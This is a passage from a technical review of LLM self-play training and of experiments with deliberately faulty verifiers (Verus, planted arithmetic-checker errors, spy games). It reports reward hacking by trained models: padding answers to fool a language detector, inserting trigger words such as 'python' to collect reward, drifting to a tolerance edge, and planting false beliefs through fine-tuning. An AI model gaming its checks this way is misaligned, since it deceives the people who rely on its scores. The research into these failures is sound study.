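The strict gate prevented collapse, but training still stalled. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then rose more slowly until about step 440, while the solver reused old tasks from the pool, and stopped rising after that.

By the late stage, only about 0.7% of proposed tasks qualified for the pool. With 128 proposals per step, that is roughly one new task per step, while the solver trains on eight. Besides passing the gate, tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current solver, and Pu and colleagues found that this difficulty requirement was the main limit on supply.

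Loosening the gate didn't help. The share of qualifying tasks stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only in the runs that collapsed, because old problems become difficult again when the solver loses the ability to do the task. A sudden rise in qualifying tasks could therefore be a warning sign of collapse. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, but they don't test this.

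A position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), draws a similar conclusion from a different coding experiment. It argues that self-play often plateaus because the loop produces more data without adding anything the model can learn from in the next round. In both accounts, the plateau comes from the supply of tasks, so checking answers more carefully would not fix it.

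However, nobody knows how much higher the score could have gone in Pu and colleagues' runs. All the gated runs ended within 0.04 of one another, and a four-billion-parameter model may have little left to learn about predicting the output of short programs. A run with a fresh supply of tasks would show whether the model had reached its limit or could have improved further.

### How far the gate deserves the credit

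Pu and colleagues say that stability is decided at the level of data rather than rewards. Their Python results fit this, but the wording can mislead because the gate is itself an execution check. A run with a strict gate and intrinsic rewards still depends on Python at every step. It shows that an execution check at the gate was enough on this task, not that self-play can do without verification.

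It is also an odd system to build in practice. The gate has to run each program to check whether it prints the same thing twice, and running it already gives the correct answer. Ignoring that answer and rewarding agreement instead makes sense as an experiment because it separates the two uses of the executor, but it saves no work.

The twin task counts against the claim more directly. With the gate off and an intrinsic reward for the proposer, changing the solver's reward from intrinsic to grounded raised the result from 0.18 to roughly 0.53, so the solver's reward determined whether that model collapsed. Pu and colleagues accept that an unambiguous language already serves much of the gate's purpose. This suggests the narrower conclusion that a gate is essential when the proposer can write tasks with no definite answer, but that a grounded solver reward can otherwise replace it.

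The runs were also too short to show that the gate prevents collapse. At eight tasks per step, 700 steps come to at most 5,600 solver tasks. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs were still improving at that point and began to decline after 6,400 to 9,600 tasks, so the gated run with intrinsic rewards might have declined later as well. It might also have been safer than those runs, because its pool received hardly any new tasks and so resembled the small, repeated training sets on which He and colleagues found majority voting to be stable. The ungated runs collapsed within the same budget, so the gate clearly delays collapse on the Python task.

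These results all come from one model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows that agreement rewards depend heavily on the starting model even when people write the questions. A model that starts out worse at reading Python might collapse even with a perfect gate, because its majority answer would more often be wrong for valid programs.

### Saved states instead of a vote

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel to the small effect of the solver's reward behind the gate, in a very different setting. It trains agents to carry out tasks in simulated environments, such as a set of phone and shopping apps. The proposer explores the environment, does something there, and then describes what it did as a task. The system saves the resulting state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching one. For comparison, Liu, Belli and colleagues also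 adapted R-Zero, which uses a majority vote as its answer key, by making the most common final state among the solver's attempts the target.

The full system also rewards the solver for completing parts of a task. This is unrelated to where the target comes from, so the fairer comparison leaves those partial rewards out. ScienceWorld is a simulated science laboratory in a house, and AppWorld is the collection of apps. An AppWorld scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes every variant of its task. Scores are percentages.

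| Benchmark | Majority vote | Saved state | Saved state with partial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 24.8 | 24.7 | 42.9 |
| AppWorld, single tasks | 47.3 | 45.8 | 59.7 |
| AppWorld, whole scenarios | 25.0 | 33.0 | 39.3 |

Replacing the vote with the saved state made no clear difference on two of the three measures but helped on the third, whole scenarios, perhaps because a vote tends to be right on the easy variants and wrong on the hard ones. Both proposers explored the environment before setting a task, so most tasks were probably achievable whichever target the solver had. As in the gated Python runs, the source of the answer key may matter less once the tasks are sound.

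On a third benchmark, the household simulator ALFWorld, the saved state scored 65.7 and the vote 24.3, but on different sets of test problems. The full system scored about 85 on both sets, so the difference in problems probably doesn't explain most of the gap. That would be a large benefit from checking, so the results on the other two benchmarks aren't conclusive. The reported error ranges come from repeated testing of a trained model, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

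### Formal proofs as the check

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off the opposite checks to those Pu and colleagues switched off, and got nearly the opposite result. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states mathematically what inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver, built on the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writes a program in Rust together with hints for a proof. A tool called Verus then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

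Each round works as follows:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool, and Verus checks them.
2. The system keeps at most one verified solution per specification and trains a new solver to imitate them, starting again from the original model.
3. It labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many attempts passed.
4. The proposer sees twelve labelled examples and writes new specifications at requested levels of difficulty.

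The proposer's parameters never change, so it cannot learn to exploit a reward. The solver learns by imitation because Verus sometimes fails to prove a correct program. A method like GRPO would push the solver away from such a program, whereas imitation leaves it out of the training data.

In the key experiment, Wilf and colleagues stopped checking the solutions and trained on all of them. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over five random seeds for the trained systems. "Seed problems only" means training on verified solutions without any new specifications, and "prompting only" is AlphaVerus, an earlier method without training.

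| Test set | Full system | Solutions unchecked | Seed problems only | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 65.6 | 31.8 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| MBPP | 25.3 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| HumanEval | 16.2 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 7.2 |

Removing the check roughly halved performance on all three sets. On the first two, self-play without verified solutions did about as well as verified training without self-play, and on HumanEval it did worse. Still, every score stayed at or above the level of prompting alone, so performance didn't collapse. One likely reason is that each round restarts from the original model, so errors can carry over only through the training examples. Training on all solutions also doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, whereas rewarding agreement can.

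Wilf and colleagues also removed the filter on specifications, their version of a data gate. On average, only 47.7% of the distinct specifications were valid, so without the filter the solver wasted more than half of its attempts and used 2.1 times as much compute. Performance didn't suffer, because no program can pass Verus under an invalid specification and so no bad example reached the training set.

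In this system, the check on answers was essential for performance and the gate only saved computing. In Pu and colleagues' Python runs, the gate was essential and the check on answers added little. The results differ because a bad specification under Verus produces no accepted answers, whereas a Python program that prints something random still produces an output for the solver to match. The twin task is like Verus in this respect, and a grounded solver didn't collapse there without a gate either. Preventing bad tasks from producing rewards seems to be what matters, and either check can do this in the right setting.

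The task supply also held up better in Wilf and colleagues' experiments. When they increased the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the success rate on Dafny2Verus rose from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading a total of 1,000 new specifications over five rounds instead of one raised the success rate from 21.0% to 42.3%.

The Dafny2Verus scores come from a model trained on that set's specifications, though never on human-written solutions. On problems it hadn't trained on, the same eightfold increase raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left the HumanEval score almost unchanged, at 14.4% and 14.3%. Five rounds are also too few to show whether the supply would eventually run out, as it did for Pu and colleagues after a few hundred steps.

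When the proposer saw the same examples in every round instead of a changing selection, the share of distinct specifications fell from 45.3% to 29.3%, and scores fell by an average of 10.6% in relative terms. Verus can't detect this loss of variety because it checks each program separately. It also doesn't check whether a specification is worth meeting, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a theorem proposer can drift towards problems that exploit its reward for difficulty.

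Verus also cannot check whether the specification expresses what somebody wanted. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Wilf and colleagues therefore describe the tool as sound with respect to the specification.

### The right output of the wrong program

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, measured this limit with Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Pu and colleagues used. They tracked particular mistakes through several rounds of self-play and varied the source of the answer key. The solver trained by imitating whichever of its own answers matched the key.

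One of the mistakes is the rounding error from the earlier examples. Before training, the model rounded halves in the wrong direction on 61% of samples, such as giving 55 for 54.5. It also often got division with negative numbers wrong. When the answer key came from running the program, both errors fell to between 4% and 19% of samples on the relevant test items, in both random seeds. When the key came from the proposer's own unchecked outputs, the correction was weaker and varied between seeds. Some of the improvement may be a general effect of training, since in one seed the rounding error fell to 37% in a control run without these tasks. Even so, this is direct evidence that an executor can correct an error that appears in most of the model's samples. An agreement reward would tend to reinforce such an error.

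The result was different when the error concerned the meaning of a request. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The proposer then wrote a specification in plain English and a program to carry it out, and the program's output became the answer key. The solver saw only the specification and the input. Because the program contained the same misreading, it produced the misread answer on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model gave the correct answer on at most 3% of samples in each of the four runs.

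They then took the answer key from a program written by the original model, which didn't have the planted error. Correct answers rose to between 23% and 58%. This is an upper bound on how much a second opinion can help, since in practice nobody has a copy of the model known to be free of the error.

Training can fail to fix a solver's error even when the answer key is right. Chauhan and colleagues planted another misreading, in which the model counts "the k-th smallest" from zero, and the model made this error on almost every sample. In the first round of one run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 tasks. But training used only tasks that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. Because the solver almost never gave the right answer, this filter discarded nearly all the tasks that could have corrected it. The error hardly changed over six rounds in one run, and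 began to decline after a slow start in another.

Correcting the model's misreading of "at most" also created a new error. In the list 2, 4, 9, two numbers are at most 5. The old misreading also gives 2, because 5 isn't in the list. After training with the correct key, the model increasingly counted the next number up, the 9, and answered 3. It overcounted this way on 18% to 38% of samples in the four runs. The training would have looked successful on a test containing only the cases that the old misreading got wrong.

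Of the 10,924 training tasks written by the fine-tuned proposers, only four had a limit missing from the list. When Chauhan and colleagues asked a proposer for these cases, it included none in 2,061 checkable tasks, although the original model included them in 27% of its own. Sometimes the proposers instead changed the specification to fit the misreading, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. An independent program that followed the new wording would then reproduce the error.

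## Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers

Chauhan and colleagues' solver kept misinterpreting "at most n" because the answer key contained the same error. Most verifiers are wrong less often than that answer key, so it matters how many errors training can tolerate. Several research groups have tested this by starting with an accurate verifier, adding errors on purpose, and scoring the trained model with the accurate version.

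### Reversed rewards and wrong labels

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still learned nearly as much mathematics as it did with correct rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also report small performance losses at moderate error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion, but they corrupted something different.

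| Study | What the researchers corrupted | Share corrupted | Loss compared with accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards for all answers to a question, reversed | 40% | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Test results for all answers to a question, reversed at random on each visit | 20% | 0.6 points |
| | | 40% | 8.4 points |
| Zhu and Kang | The answer key, replaced by one of the model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 points |
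| | | 100% | 9.8 points |

(The figure for Lv and colleagues comes from Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.)

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with sixteen answers per problem and three tests per answer. The average test score late in training was 0.890 with accurate tests, 0.870 with test results reversed for 30% of answer groups, 0.806 with 40% and 0.355 with 50%. They don't name a safe error rate. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

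Reversing every reward in a group does limited damage because it only changes the sign of the update. With one correct answer out of four, for example, the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 become −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its normal size, and at 50% the updates cancel out.

Reversing the verdicts on individual answers or the results of individual tests did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered peak scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points on two models, though each setting had only one or two runs. Part of the reason may be groups in which all sixteen answers fail. Reversing the whole group makes every answer count as a pass, so the group still gives no training signal. If each answer has a separate 10% chance of reversal, 81% of such groups end up with at least one rewarded failure. A single rewarded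 answer among sixteen gets an advantage of nearly +4.

Zhu and Kang kept the checking rule but changed the reference answers. They used an existing set of maths problems labelled with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Earlier researchers had found that the model improved a great deal even when trained on these labels. But some of the labels were actually right answers in another form, or valid alternatives, so Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data. Trained on the remaining labels, which were all wrong, the model scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than one trained on correct labels and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also received about two and a half times as much reward as the model trained on correct labels, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

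Human mistakes had a similar effect. Of 600 database-query exercises from a public collection, 372 needed correcting. Five models trained on the original exercises scored 5.7 to 12.1 points below the same models trained on the corrected set.

The results conflict less than the titles do, because Lv and colleagues emphasise how much of the improvement survives and Zhu and Kang emphasise how much is lost. When half the labels were wrong, the five GRPO variants that Zhu and Kang tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. Lv and colleagues found a similar loss, 3.8 points, at 40% noise.

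The kind of error still matters, because a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time, whereas a reversed reward credits all wrong answers equally and, if the errors are random, the next verdict on the same question is probably right. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that a wrong label has this effect only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals don't resemble rule-based verifiers, which repeat their mistakes. That objection seems right for self-play with an executor.

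One disagreement remains over which models can tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. Rad and colleagues' theory, however, predicts only slower learning at that rate, because Youden's J is still positive (0.4). *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that tolerance depends on how well the model already performs the task.

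Qwen models can also improve on MATH-500, the benchmark behind the 40% result, for reasons that have little to do with the verifier's verdicts. Lv and colleagues got Qwen2.5-7B above 70% by rewarding typical reasoning phrases without checking the answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about how good a verifier has to be for other models and tasks.

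Plesner and colleagues also tried a verifier whose errors were not random, replacing the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the code that passed the tests, so the smaller one's main fault was probably accepting code that failed. But they ran each judge only once, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern.

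### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in an exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A generator supplied as many new problems as training needed, each with a known exact answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each.

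They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, which the model may learn to include or avoid. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
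| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

(Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 at the sampling temperature used in training. Less random sampling alone raised Qwen to 53.3, so its plateaus in the sixties are modest improvements.)

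Rejecting right answers mostly slowed training. When the verifier rejected a common formula layout, the models learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. The most extreme verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant almost all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then got better at the arithmetic. Training still worked because every answer the verifier accepted was right.

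"Delay" may understate some of these results. OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, and 500 steps are too few to show that it would have caught up. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject and can't improve on it.

Accepting answers within 10% of the correct one had a different effect. If the right answer is 79.637, this margin admits anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The models soon learned to give answers within the margin, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. In almost every group, all the answers then received the same reward, which gave no training signal, and progress stopped. Longer training doesn't help at that point, though occasionally switching to an exact verifier can. Accuracy mostly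 held steady, presumably because getting close still takes some arithmetic. With another GRPO variant, accuracy began to fall after about 200 steps.

Outcomes differed most between the two trigger words. Both models plateaued when the verifier rewarded "Certainly" and collapsed when it rewarded "python". The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

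There is no single error rate that a verifier has to stay below. The models still learned when the verifier rejected almost every right answer at the start, but accepting "python" ruined both of them, even though few answers contained the word at first. The effect of an error also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so accepting it had no effect, but the model collapsed under nearly every near-miss rule, including ones that only held back the base models.

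### Conditional advantage

The two words had different effects because the models behaved differently when they used them. When "Certainly" earned a reward, the models opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. When "python" earned a reward, they wrote Python-like code, which was never run, and then gave an arbitrary number. In one case, the model answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

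Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the one an exact verifier would give. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question. One right answer and one wrong answer contain "Certainly", and two wrong answers contain "python". The first column of numbers shows the true advantages, and the other two show the advantages each faulty verifier would give.

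| Answer | Exact verifier | Accepts "Certainly" | Accepts "python" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with "Certainly" | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, with "Certainly" | −0.58 | +1.00 | −1.73 |
| Wrong, with "python" | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, with "python" | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2 = +0.58, and that of "python" is −0.58. Rewarding "Certainly" favours two answers, one of which is right, so their accuracy is 50%, compared with 25% overall. Accuracy can therefore rise until every answer contains the word, and then it stalls. Rewarding "python" makes two wrong answers more probable along with the right one. The wrong answers probably dominate in the long run, because writing "python" earns a reward on every question, whereas a right answer has to be worked out each time.

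To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues took 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about sixty phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. These four show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
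|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether the phrase was common or rare. The phrase is correlated with correct work, so it becomes more common as the model improves, and eventually the verifier accepts everything.

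When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the rewarded phrase was. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The one rewarded for "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. At the start, about 16% of OLMo's answers were right. "Reason step by" was nearly as common as right answers, which were almost three times as common as "let me verify". Correct answers may have earned reward often enough for the model to drop the rarer phrase.

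Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a drop in accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the four phrases above don't fit that. "To the result" has the largest product in magnitude, 0.033, but reduced accuracy far less than "reason step by", at 0.017. The sign of the advantage and the frequency predict the kind of outcome, but not the size of the loss. The test also covers a narrow range of frequencies on one task.

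The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier wrongly rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. The models stopped using the trick at 50%, where a model that gets more than half of its sums right earns more reward by doing them. Some triggers are also hard to produce on purpose. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the models mostly failed to hit the range often enough for the flaw to do more than slow their training.

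In practice, conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one, because calculating it requires an exact verifier for at least a sample of answers, and someone must first suspect the trigger.

### Why a one-sided error is worse

Egashira and colleagues then halved the near-miss margin, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. Models trained with this one-sided rule did worse than those trained with the symmetric one, especially OLMo, even though the one-sided rule accepts fewer wrong answers and so looks like a better verifier before training.

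Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's guesses land up to 5 above or below its target. If the verifier accepts answers from 90 to 110, a model that aims for 100 always gets the reward, though it has no incentive to be more exact. If the verifier accepts answers from 100 to 110, about half of that model's guesses are too low, and it has to aim for 105 to always get the reward.

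This matches Yi and colleagues' result that a model converges to the centre of what the verifier accepts, however strict the verifier is. When a verifier allows some tolerance, centring that tolerance on the right answer can matter more than making it narrow.

### From fixed tasks to a proposer

All of these experiments drew their tasks from a fixed source, so training could not shift the mix towards tasks that the verifier marks wrongly. A self-play proposer can cause that shift, and its reward determines which errors become more common. If the verifier wrongly rejects seven out of eight right answers to some kind of task, a solver that has mastered it appears to succeed one time in eight. Absolute Zero's proposer would then get its maximum reward for a task from which the solver can learn nothing more. False negatives only delayed learning on fixed tasks, but in self-play the tasks that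 produce them could fill the training pool and cause a plateau.

If a faulty verifier gave false positives for a word like "python" on every task, the solver would always succeed and the proposer would get no reward. This may offer some protection by discouraging tasks on which the trick always works, but it doesn't discourage tasks on which the trick works one time in eight and the solver never finds the right answer.

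A proposer also affects how often a trigger appears in answers. The trigger "Let me verify" did no harm because few answers contained it, but it could if a proposer's tasks happened to elicit the phrase more often.

Experiments with fixed tasks probably make faulty verifiers look safer than they would be in self-play, particularly verifiers that reject right answers. This is an inference from the reward formulas, since Egashira and colleagues didn't train a proposer. Most of their runs also had only one planted error, and errors can interact. On its own, rejecting English answers delayed OLMo's training, and accepting "Certainly" caused a plateau, but the model collapsed completely in one version of the experiment that combined the two errors.

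## Experiments that alternate self-play with verified rewards

Self-play training that can't always verify its rewards might still work if it verifies them periodically. Training would alternate between a reward that the models produce among themselves and one that a rule can check, and the checked phases would correct problems that arose in the unchecked ones. Researchers have tried this in two games about finding a spy, and have tested the principle more directly with a faulty verifier.

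Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Vision-Zero*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) trained vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, on a version of the party game Who Is the Spy. They argue that self-play alone tends to settle into a local equilibrium, much as Tseng and colleagues suspect of KataGo, and that a model trained with RLVR alone stops learning once it has mastered the available questions. Their algorithm alternates between the two, which they claim sustains improvement.

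### A spy game about pictures

One model plays all five players under different prompts. Four are civilians, who see the same picture, and the fifth is the spy, who doesn't. In each of two rounds, the players take turns describing the picture in one sentence. They can read the earlier clues but not the reasoning behind them, so the spy has to infer what the picture contains from the other players' clues and describe it plausibly. Only the civilians then vote, in private, on who the spy is, or answer "n/a" if they can't tell.

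The spy's image is described as blank in the paper's main text but as an altered copy of the picture in the appendix. In the altered copies, two of the four to six objects in a computer-rendered scene change colour and shape, or two values in a chart are swapped. This changes the game, because a spy with an altered copy can describe most of the picture truthfully, while a spy with a blank image must rely on the clues alone. The choice may not matter much. In one test, the researchers spoiled a fifth of the data, half of it by blanking the spy's image and half by leaving it unaltered, and the average score on six benchmarks fell by only 0.2 points.

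Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three sets of images that need no labels: 2,000 rendered scenes, 1,000 charts and 1,000 real-world images.

### One round of votes

The clue stage is the self-play part. Its rewards depend on how many votes each player attracts:

spy's reward = −0.1 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian)

civilian's reward = 0.025 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian) − 0.1 × (own votes − average votes per civilian)

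The five rewards always add up to zero. The second half of the civilian's formula penalises a civilian who looks more suspicious than the others.

In the decision stage, each civilian earns +1 for naming the spy, −0.5 for voting "n/a" and −1 for naming a civilian. GRPO then compares the four civilians' rewards with one another.

If civilians A and B vote for the spy, C votes for B, and D answers "n/a", the spy has two votes, B has one, and the civilians average 0.25 votes.

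| Player | Votes received | Clue reward | Own vote | Decision reward | Decision advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | 2 | −0.175 | – | – | – |
| A | 0 | +0.069 | Spy | +1 | +0.98 |
| B | 1 | −0.031 | Spy | +1 | +0.98 |
| C | 0 | +0.069 | B | −1 | −1.26 |
| D | 0 | +0.069 | "n/a" | −0.5 | −0.70 |

B found the spy but gave a clue that C distrusted, so B does well in the last column and badly in the third. Each update uses only one of the two rewards.

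The system also subtracts each role's running average from the clue rewards, as SPIRAL does. If spies have averaged −0.2, this spy's −0.175 counts as +0.025, even though two players caught it.

Guessing earns a higher average reward than answering "n/a" when the guess has more than a one-in-four chance of being right. A civilian who picks at random among the four other players has exactly that chance, so the reward encourages abstaining only when the clues are unhelpful or misleading.

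The game assigns the spy's identity, so votes can be checked against it without anyone labeling the pictures or supplying answers to benchmark questions. Within the game, this makes the decision stage RLVR with an exact verifier. The clue reward is not verified this way. It depends on how the model votes, so a true clue that arouses suspicion loses reward and an invented one that nobody questions gains it. Verification affects the clues only indirectly, by making the voters better judges of them.

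### When training changes stage

The system tracks how often the votes are right and how often they are "n/a", using the same kind of running average as SPIRAL, in which each new value counts for 5%.

Training begins with the decision stage. It moves to the clue stage when average accuracy reaches 90% and the "n/a" average is no more than 10%, which suggests that the spy has become too easy to find. It moves back when the average error reaches 40% or the "n/a" average reaches 50%. Each stage lasts at least five updates. The settings list a limit of twenty rounds before a forced change, but the published algorithm doesn't include it.

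Both averages start from zero, which delays the first switch. If every vote were right from the first update, the accuracy average after t updates would be 1 − 0.95^t, and it would not reach 90% until the 45th update of a 100-update run. If the twenty-round limit applied, it would have forced the first switch much earlier, regardless of the model's accuracy. The accuracy average can't exceed 64% at that point, so the recorded error would be at least 36%, close to the 40% threshold for switching back.

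### What alternation added to Vision-Zero

To test the algorithm, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways. One run trained only the clues (pure self-play), another trained only the votes (pure RLVR), and the third alternated between the two. On LogicVista, a set of logic questions about pictures, the alternating run scored 2% higher than pure self-play and 1% higher than pure RLVR.

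Clue-only training reportedly improved more slowly and levelled off early. The proposed explanation is that voters who can't tell the spy from the civilians give the clue-givers an uninformative reward. J-Zero's scores also levelled off early when its judge stayed frozen.

The measured difference is small, however. LogicVista has 448 questions, so alternation's leads are about nine questions and about four. Even if two models gave different results on only one question in ten, the sampling error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.5 points. The paper also reports two LogicVista scores for what appears to be the same configuration, with four civilians, two rounds of clues and rendered scenes. The scores are 49.8 in the main results and 51.8 in a later comparison of player numbers, a gap as large as alternation's lead over self-play.

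Another weakness in the comparison is that the alternating run trained two skills, while each of the other runs trained one. Its lead could come from learning both to give clues and to judge them, rather than from alternating between them. A run that updated both skills in every iteration would help separate these explanations, but *Vision-Zero* doesn't include one.

The broader results show that the game teaches something useful. Across six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, the average rose from 41.1 to 44.3 with rendered scenes and 44.5 with real-world images. (The paper prints an average of 43.3 for charts, but the six scores listed there average 44.3. Some appendix tables give 44.1 for rendered scenes.) In 100 games against the untrained model, Qwen's win rate rose from 50% to 71%. With two models from another family, InternVL3, the game also did better than ordinary RLVR on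 a collection of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | RLVR on maths problems | Vision-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8 | 45.4 | 47.4 |

None of these figures isolates the effect of alternating self-play with verified rewards. The running averages for each role seem to matter far more. Without them, the Qwen model's mean score on six benchmarks fell to 37.4, below that of the untrained model.

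One hundred iterations are also too few to justify the word "sustained". The March 2026 revision doesn't report a longer run or repeated seeds, and it doesn't say whether the three runs in the ablation used equal compute. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs on the hardest problems were still improving at 100 iterations. Those runs used different models and rewards, but a method meant to prevent late failures needs a test long enough for them to appear. At most, the ablation suggests that alternation helps over a short run.

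### SpyRL: the same game with documents

In July 2026, several of the same researchers adapted the game to text in a system called SpyRL, described in *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). All five players receive a document, but the spy's copy is missing a continuous stretch, which is 20% of a government report or story prompt, or 40% of a mathematical text. Each player then writes a summary, a story, or a maths problem with its solution, depending on the domain. The players read one another's work and vote on whose copy was incomplete.

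A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 if not. The writers' rewards follow the same formula as the clue rewards in Vision-Zero. The idea is that missing information makes writing worse, so a player who writes well should escape suspicion.

Wang, Shi and colleagues describe this as turning an open-ended task into one with verifiable rewards, which is true of the votes. But the writers' reward still depends on how other copies of the model judge their work, and a comment in the paper's pseudocode labels this reward "non-verifiable". In the maths version, nothing checks whether the solution is correct.

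As an outside check on the votes, GPT-4o ranked the five outputs by quality in 100 games. Outputs that received more votes tended to rank lower, for both summaries and stories. This is evidence that the reward tracks quality, at least as GPT-4o judges it, but detecting drift would require the same comparison at several points in a run.

The ablations make a stronger case for alternation than Vision-Zero's did. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B.

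| What training updated | Start | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 68.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Writing only | 68.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Writing and votes, alternating | 68.2 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 79.5 |

Alternating between the stages gained 11.3 points, more than twice the combined gains from training on each stage alone. If the stages took equal turns, the alternating run used half as many writing updates as the writing-only run. Accuracy reached 71.6 in another version, where all players received the complete document and there was no spy.

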